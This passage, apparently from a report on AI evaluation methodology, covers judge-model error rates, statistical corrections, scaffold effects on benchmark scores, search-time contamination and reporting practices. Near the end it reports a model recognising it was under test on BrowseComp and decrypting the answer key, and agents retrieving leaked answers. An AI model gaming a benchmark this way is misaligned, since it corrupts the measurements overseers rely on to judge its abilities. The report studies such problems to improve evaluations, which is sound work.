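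Claude's 84.9% is only 5.3 points above the 79.6% that a judge would have reached by rejecting every answer, since just 20.4% of the systems' answers were right. The retrieved material barely helped Claude, because it contained at most eight passages, and a median may depend on hundreds of papers.

When Qwen3-14B saw only questions and answers, it gave first place to the system that answered from memory. That system was the worst of the six, with 4.2% of its answers right, but Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of its wrong answers. A smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted 91.3% of them and also ranked the system first. Both judges may have been unusually likely to accept wrong answers here, because Qwen3-14B had written all the answers and the two models are closely related. Claude's ranking was much better, with two of the 15 pairs of systems in the wrong order.

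A grader that lacks a tool can also favour the system that has it. Without the computed answer, Claude accepted 46.6% of the SQL system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that retrieved text. It estimated the SQL system's accuracy at 66.4%, but the true figure was 52.6%. Seeing the queries and their results helped Claude catch mistakes such as calculating a mean instead of a median, but it still accepted 26% of the wrong answers.

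A grader can estimate average accuracy well while misjudging many individual answers. With the retrieved material, Claude estimated the systems' accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%. But for every 1,000 answers, it rejected about 68 of the 204 right ones and accepted about 71 of the 796 wrong ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, but they might not on a benchmark with a different share of right answers.

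### When people didn't check either

So far the comparison has assumed that the human verdicts are correct. But people who lack the time or tools to check an answer may judge it by its style, as a judge model might, and if both make the same mistakes, they will agree on wrong verdicts.

Suppose a person and a model judge compare pairs of answers about current events without looking anything up. One answer in each pair is correct. The person and the model each independently choose the better-written answer 90% of the time, and that answer is correct in half the pairs. They agree on 82% of the pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but each chooses the correct answer only half the time.

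If the evaluators then give the judge a search engine and its accuracy rises to 95%, its agreement with the people drops to 50%. Anyone who treats the people's verdicts as the standard will conclude that search made the judge worse, and may reject the tool that made it more accurate.

Shared mistakes can distort agreement even when people are fairly accurate. In the test with planted factual errors, annotators who chose a winner picked the sound answer 77% of the time. A judge that copied all their choices would agree with them completely and be right 77% of the time. A judge that was right 80% of the time, but made its mistakes independently of theirs, would agree with them only 66% of the time.

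A judge that has learned Search Arena voters' preference for answers with many citations will agree with those voters more often without being better at checking sources. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that judges trained on human evaluations inherit the biases in those evaluations.

Real votes provide some evidence that judges tend to disagree with voters on the same battles. In Han and Kim's study, three inexpensive judges from different companies all chose a winner in 2,351 battles. All three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of those battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. Because each battle had only one vote, it is unclear whether the judges share a bias or those voters made choices that most people would reject.

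Claude Haiku 4.5 also matched the voters better than the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did, with a tau of 0.89 against 0.67. As Han and Kim point out, this shows that Haiku's preferences are closer to the voters', but not that its verdicts are more correct. Opus might detect errors that voters missed, or it might favor different qualities in an answer.

The choice of people can affect agreement more than the choice of judge. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared a judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers (people recruited online for small paid tasks). Across four qualities, including coherence and relevance, the judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

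Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's did. Making the judge 64 times larger raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left its correlation with the crowdworkers near zero.

Narayanan couldn't determine why the groups differed. Both received the same instructions, but the experts rated the summaries twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round. Still, the result shows that human ratings can be consistent without measuring what the evaluator wants. For example, annotators can agree closely when they all skip the fact-checking.

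### Reporting the groups separately

The simplest correction is to calculate both percent agreement and kappa separately for tool-dependent and ordinary items. In the earlier example, readers would see 80% agreement on ordinary items and 50% on tool-dependent ones instead of a single 74%. They could then trust the judge on ordinary items and look for another grader for the tool-dependent ones.

Measuring agreement separately for tool-dependent items and other items requires enough human verdicts in each group. If people grade 200 items, 40 of which depend on a tool, and the judge agrees with them on 50% of those 40, the sampling error on that figure is about 15 points either way. Evaluators can reduce the error by having people grade a larger share of the tool-dependent items, but they must then weight the groups by their true sizes when calculating overall agreement.

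The method fails if the labels don't match what the judge can check. The labels should reflect that judge's knowledge and the evidence it receives, so evaluators may need to revise them when they change judges.

### Adjusting for the judge's error rates

Separate agreement figures show where the judge is weak, but they don't correct a system's score. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the score by using the judge's error rates to estimate how many answers are right. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

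The formula needs two rates, which evaluators measure on a sample of answers that people have graded. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If a system's true accuracy is θ, the judge accepts q₁ of its right answers and 1 − q₀ of its wrong ones, so the share it accepts is:

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

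θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

MM-ToolSandBox provides the figures for an example. Its Claude judge accepted 32 of the 44 attempts that experts passed and rejected 54 of the 56 that they failed, so q₁ is 0.727 and q₀ is 0.964. On the full benchmark of 258 tasks, the judge gave the agent Claude 4.5 Opus a success rate of 48.8%. The adjusted estimate is:

θ = (0.488 + 0.964 − 1) / (0.964 + 0.727 − 1) = 0.452 / 0.691 ≈ 65%

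The estimate is higher because this judge rejects many successful attempts and accepts few failed ones. But the estimate is very uncertain, since the error rates come from only 100 attempts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. Here, the interval runs from about 52% to 84%.

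Scores from the benchmark's other judges provide a rough check. Gemini 3.0 Flash gave Opus 53.5% and Qwen 3.5-397B gave it 58.5%. Adjusted for each judge's error rates, these scores become about 55% and 54%. The adjustment leaves the three judges' estimates as far apart as their raw scores were, though sampling error could explain the remaining differences.

The adjustment's main assumption is that the judge has the same error rates on the graded sample as on the answers being scored. Missing tools can easily make this assumption false. In the perovskite experiment, Claude saw only questions and answers, and its overall sensitivity was 0.693 and its specificity 0.889. It gave the SQL system a score of 66.4%. Adjusting that score with these rates produces an estimate of 95%, but the true accuracy was 52.6%. The adjustment moves the score in the wrong direction because Claude accepted far more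 wrong answers from the SQL system than from the others.

Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Adjusting both models' scores with the same error rates increased this false deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind Qwen to 53 points ahead, which was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

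The formula also fails when the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, because then q₀ + q₁ = 1 and the denominator is zero. If the judge does only slightly better than chance, the denominator is small and magnifies sampling error. A judge that lacks a tool should be expected to perform near chance on items that depend on it, so the formula is least useful for those items.

The formula can also fail when there are few labels or when the judge flags nothing. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of its four adjusted rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, the judge flagged no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. The formula couldn't recover any of them because it had no flags to adjust.

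### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's average score on all the answers and corrects it by the judge's average error on a sample that people have graded. Suppose a judge accepts 660 of 1,000 answers. People with the necessary tools check a random 100 of the 1,000 and find 53 correct, while the judge had accepted 67 of the same 100. The judge's acceptance rate on the sample was 14 points too high, so the estimated share of correct answers among all 1,000 is 66% minus 14 points, or 52%.

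This method works even if the judge is no better than chance. A version called PPI++ gives the judge's scores less weight when they are of little help in predicting the human verdicts. For a judge that guesses, the weight falls to about zero, so the estimate is about what the human sample alone would give. The judge saves no human work on those items.

This correction assumes that the judge's average error is the same in the sample as in the full set. A random sample ensures this apart from sampling error, but an old or hand-picked one may not. Lee, Zeng and colleagues studied a simulated judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 25% of the answers in the sample are right, the judge accepts 45%, which is 20 points too high. On a new set with 50% right answers, it accepts 60%, and subtracting 20 points gives 40%, which is ten points too low. The Rogan–Gladen formula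 gives the correct 50% because it uses the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers, which haven't changed.

Prediction-powered inference is safer when people can grade a fresh random sample of each system's answers, while Rogan–Gladen can reuse older labels if the judge's error rates are stable. On the biology questions, Fiedler found that the prediction-powered method PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, which fell outside its confidence interval.

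When a judge grades some kinds of question well and others poorly, evaluators can estimate its error separately for each kind. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) found that this gave considerably narrower confidence intervals than a single overall correction. For a judge without search, the obvious way to group questions is by whether it can check the answers, with more of the human grading going to questions it can't check.

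All these corrections treat the human verdicts as correct. In the earlier example, where people and the judge both preferred the better-written answer, prediction-powered inference would measure almost no average error in the judge's verdicts, although both were wrong half the time. People who grade tool-dependent items therefore need to look up the facts or run the code themselves. This may be impractical for some questions. Han, Zhou and Yuan computed their answers from the database because no reviewer could combine hundreds of device records by hand.

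## Giving every system the same tools, and reporting what it had

Statistical corrections can adjust for a judge's errors, but they can't show how a model would have scored with a tool it didn't have. Evaluators therefore have to decide which tools each model gets before the test starts. They can give every model the same standard set, or test each model in the best set-up its developer can offer.

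Giving every model the same tools shows which one does more with those tools, which is useful to a company choosing a model for a scaffold it has already built. Testing each model in its best set-up shows which complete system does best, which matters more to someone buying a finished product or assessing what an attacker could do. But a system may come first because it has a better search engine or because more engineering work went into it. Using the same tools removes those differences, though the tools may suit some models better than others.

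*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, provides a standard set of tools for scientific research. It has more than 2,400 problems in 11 parts, and each part comes with the tools it needs. For questions about the scientific literature, agents can search a large collection of papers, follow citations and retrieve short passages. For programming and data analysis, they get a Python notebook that keeps its variables from one call to the next.

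The literature search can leave out papers published after a chosen date. In the test of finding papers, for example, agents see only papers from before 1 June 2025, so later publications can't change the results. The team also removed questions that agents couldn't answer with these tools. Bragg and colleagues point out that without a shared search tool, an agent may win only because it had a more relevant source of information. Their leaderboard also accounts for each agent's tools and running costs.

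### The same models in different scaffolds

In June 2026, a controlled comparison measured how much a score can depend on the scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on 139 of GAIA's questions, with three attempts at each. GAIA's own string match graded the answers, so no judge model affected the results. Extended reasoning was off for every model. The three scaffolds worked as follows:

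- In ReAct, the standard loop, the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools.
- In planner-actor-rater, the model plays three roles. It writes a plan, carries it out with tools, and then reviews the answer and can send it back for more work.
- In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools, then follows the plan in a fresh prompt with tools.

The table shows accuracy on the 86 harder questions (Level 2). It leaves out attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's API, which affected only the Claude models.

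| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

A different model scores highest with each scaffold. If ReAct were the standard, Opus would trail GPT-5.5 by about 20 points. If each model used whichever of the three scaffolds suited it best, Gemini, Opus and GPT-5.5 would score 86%, 84% and 82%, and those differences are too small to rank the models on 86 questions.

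The scaffolds differed in their tools as well as their loops, so the 28-point range for Opus can't be attributed to the loop alone. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor instead. Because those two had identical tools, comparing them gives a better measure of the loop's effect. Opus scored about the same with both, Haiku scored 26 points lower with planner-then-executor, and Gemini scored 11 points higher with it. The loop alone can therefore make a large difference, and whether it helps or hurts depends on the model.

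Even tools described as "identical" can differ between companies' models. The search tool used each provider's own search engine where one was available, so part of the difference between Gemini and GPT-5.5 may come from their search engines.

Before running the tests, Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for more capable models. On the 53 easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on the harder questions Opus had the largest gap. More tool use didn't explain the better scores. On the harder questions, models averaged 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct and six to nine with the other scaffolds.

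Starace had to change the test software to give Gemini the same tools as the other models. The study used Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Since March 2026, Google's API had allowed Gemini 3 models to combine Google's search with a developer's other tools, but the study's version of Inspect still stopped with an error when a test combined them. Starace edited two parts of the code and confirmed that Gemini could then complete a question that had failed before. Without this patch, Gemini alone would have lacked either Google's search or the other tools. Updating Inspect overwrites the patch, so anyone who repeats the test has to check that it is still in place.

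Scaffolds also mattered on other benchmarks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks, and on two of the benchmarks they ran the same models in both a specialised scaffold and a general one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research results, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where they fix bugs in real software. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

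On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models did better in a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. Making either scaffold the standard would have favoured one company. The cost of a run also ranged from $171 for GPT-5 in SeeAct to $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse, though their accuracy differed by only two points. Those two runs used different models as well as different scaffolds, so they don't show how much of the ninefold difference in cost is due to the scaffold.

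A scaffold can also lower a score by contradicting the benchmark's instructions. AssistantBench tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the scaffold told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore returned their reasons for declining, and the benchmark treated those as an answer.

Starace recommends trying at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a result depends on the scaffold. An evaluator could publish each model's scores in both a shared scaffold and the best scaffold tested, so that readers can use whichever answers their question.

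### Problems with the live web

Giving every system the same search tool doesn't guarantee a fair comparison if the tool searches the live web, because the web changes between tests. Suppose a question asks how many publications a researcher's website lists, and the stored answer is seven. If the researcher adds another, the grader will mark a correct count of eight as wrong.

Automated tools also can't open every page. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to download the pages that o3 had cited as evidence for 1,142 BrowseComp questions. At least one page failed to download for 137 of the questions (12%). o3 had made up some of the addresses, so the share of questions with real but inaccessible pages is lower.

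Kapoor and colleagues found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser, an unavailable file or a missing software library. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause all of those failures, because an agent can meet one and still fail for another reason.

A model with web access may also find the benchmark's own questions and answers, which researchers call search-time contamination. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, measured how often three Perplexity search agents did this. The team recorded the addresses of the pages the agents retrieved and looked among them for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. The agents retrieved such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam,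 1% of those in SimpleQA, and 2% to 4% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

When the team blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, blocking the site lowers the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point (0.034 × 15). That could still change the order of two closely ranked models.

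The check looked only at addresses, as Anthropic's filter for Humanity's Last Exam did. It flagged any Hugging Face address containing "hle", which could include an unrelated dataset with "athletes" in its address. The rate also depends on the search tool. In the same study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face.

A later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined the text of the pages as well as their addresses. It tested the open-weight agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent retrieved pages containing both the question and its answer. After it retrieved such a page, the share of correct provisional answers rose from 19% to 79% by the next step. The increase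 is somewhat exaggerated because a step with no provisional answer counted as wrong.

Frequent leaks don't necessarily raise a score by much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. But it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so search could have added at most three points.

The largest score inflation Wang and colleagues report is 4%, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the difference between Tongyi's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its accuracy on those for which the search returned no suspicious addresses (20.8%). However, the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. The detector found explicit answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could raise accuracy by at most two percentage points.

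Restricting search to trusted sources doesn't prevent leaks if the benchmark comes from those sources. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions, but its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed papers.

Models can also look for the answers deliberately. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, reports that during a BrowseComp run in 2026 the model worked out that it was taking a test, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. Encryption therefore no longer reliably protects the answers.

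Anthropic also corrected the BrowseComp scores in its system card for the model. An improved check flagged 11 questions that the multi-agent version had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. The system still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it by almost 0.9 points. When Anthropic reran 11 flagged questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system got only five right.

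### Searching a stored collection

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by having models search a stored collection of documents. For BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues assembled 100,195 web documents to accompany questions from BrowseComp. Every model searches the same documents, later tests can reuse them, and no website can block a visit. Models also can't search the rest of the web for an answer key.

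To build the collection, the team gave o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find supporting pages. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking whether the pages supported every part of the question. The team also broke the questions into simpler searches and added the results as distracting documents, so the right pages would remain hard to find.

A stored collection lets evaluators change the search tool while keeping the documents the same. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, an older method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that matches queries to documents by meaning.

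| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the better search tool, helped every model, but some more than others. Gemini led Opus by 3.5 points with BM25, a lead close to the limit of sampling error, and trailed it by 7.5 points with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. A standard tool can favour one model even when all of them search the same documents.

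When given all the supporting documents directly, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so most of its errors when searching came from not finding the evidence. The searches returned only the beginning of each document. Adding a tool that opened whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6% with the better search method.

BrowseComp-Plus has these advantages, but it keeps only 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. It dropped questions when o3 supplied no evidence, software couldn't download a page, or annotators couldn't confirm the evidence with reasonable effort. The remaining questions are probably easier to research than the original set, so scores on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

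The collection is also tiny compared with the web. To test whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues enlarged it to about 9.8 million documents. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the better search tool and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. The better tool still led, but its advantage shrank from about seven points to less than two. They concluded that the original collection was large enough, but they tested only two weak models. *CORE* (2026) uses a newer version of the benchmark that has 553 million documents and keeps only questions that the larger collection can support at every step.

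A stored collection can't supply yesterday's share price or test whether a model can fill in a form on a website. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on a training method for search agents, describes this as a trade-off between realistic browsing conditions and controlled, reproducible evaluation. Someone choosing a product for daily web research still needs a test on the live web, ideally one that runs all the products on the same days.

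Storing the documents also doesn't stop a model from answering questions from memory, as MiniMax M2.5 could for many in BrowseComp. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that some base models (models before their final stages of training) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in the prompt. Giving no credit for those examples changed the models' ranking. Evaluators who use a stored collection should therefore also report a score without search.

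### What an evaluation should publish

Readers can interpret results from any of these set-ups if the evaluators record which tools each system had and what happened during the test. The table shows such a record for an invented benchmark of 500 questions.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools offered to the model | The provider's web search, with Hugging Face blocked, and a Python sandbox without internet access |
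| Tools offered to the grader | A Python sandbox and no web search, with reference answers for 420 questions |
| Tools the model used | Search on 410 questions and Python on 95 |
| Dates | Answers from 3 to 5 November 2026, grading on 9 November |
| Failed calls | 61 of 1,900 searches, affecting 38 questions |
| Results | 310 right, 120 wrong, 30 declined, 25 ended by technical errors, 15 that the grader couldn't assess |

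The model scores 62% if the evaluators count everything except a right answer as a failure, and 67% if they leave out the 40 questions with technical errors or no verdict. It would score 70% if it had answered all 40 correctly. A reader who sees only "62%" can't tell that problems with the test may have lowered the score by up to eight points.

The record needs to list the tools a model used as well as those it had, because the two can differ greatly. On BrowseComp-Plus, every model received instructions to use the search tool. GPT-5 searched more than 20 times per question, while Qwen3-32B searched less than once on average. Labeling both results only "with search" would hide this difference.

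Even when a test uses a stored collection, the record should give the date, the exact model version and the host. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an API name without notice. OpenRouter could also serve the same model at different levels of numerical precision under a single name.

Technical errors can change a score considerably. Starace reports that Claude Opus 4.7 made 258 attempts at GAIA's harder questions in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, of which 180 were right, 32 were wrong and 46 ended in errors. Opus was right on 70% of all attempts but 85% of completed ones. In 43 of the 46 cases that ended in errors, Anthropic's API had returned an error code that the company's software library didn't recognise. Starace lists each type of error separately, so readers can calculate either score.

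The appropriate score depends on the purpose of the test. Someone comparing complete systems has good reason to count a provider's faults as failures, because customers would encounter them too, but for comparing models it would be better to fix the fault and rerun the attempts.

Han and colleagues ask evaluators to disclose how they filtered search results, how they checked for leaked answers, and how the scores changed after they dealt with the leaks. The record above includes a blocked site but no check for leaks, so it needs another entry, such as "leaked answers found for 9 questions, 6 still correct after a rerun".

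They don't recommend reporting the grader's tools or the number of failed calls, but they count technical failures separately in their own results. Sonar Deep Research, one of the three Perplexity agents, had 121 API failures on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and the team calculated its leak rate from the other 2,379.

The guidance also recommends publishing complete logs for open-source agents and summaries for proprietary ones. Outside evaluators often can't produce complete logs for commercial research agents, which may return only a report and a list of web addresses, as Wang and colleagues note. The developer would have to supply records of the searches and failed calls.

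Publishing complete logs is risky because they can contain the benchmark's questions and answers, which later models may find online. Evaluators can publish the counts and give the logs only to researchers who register and agree not to repost them.
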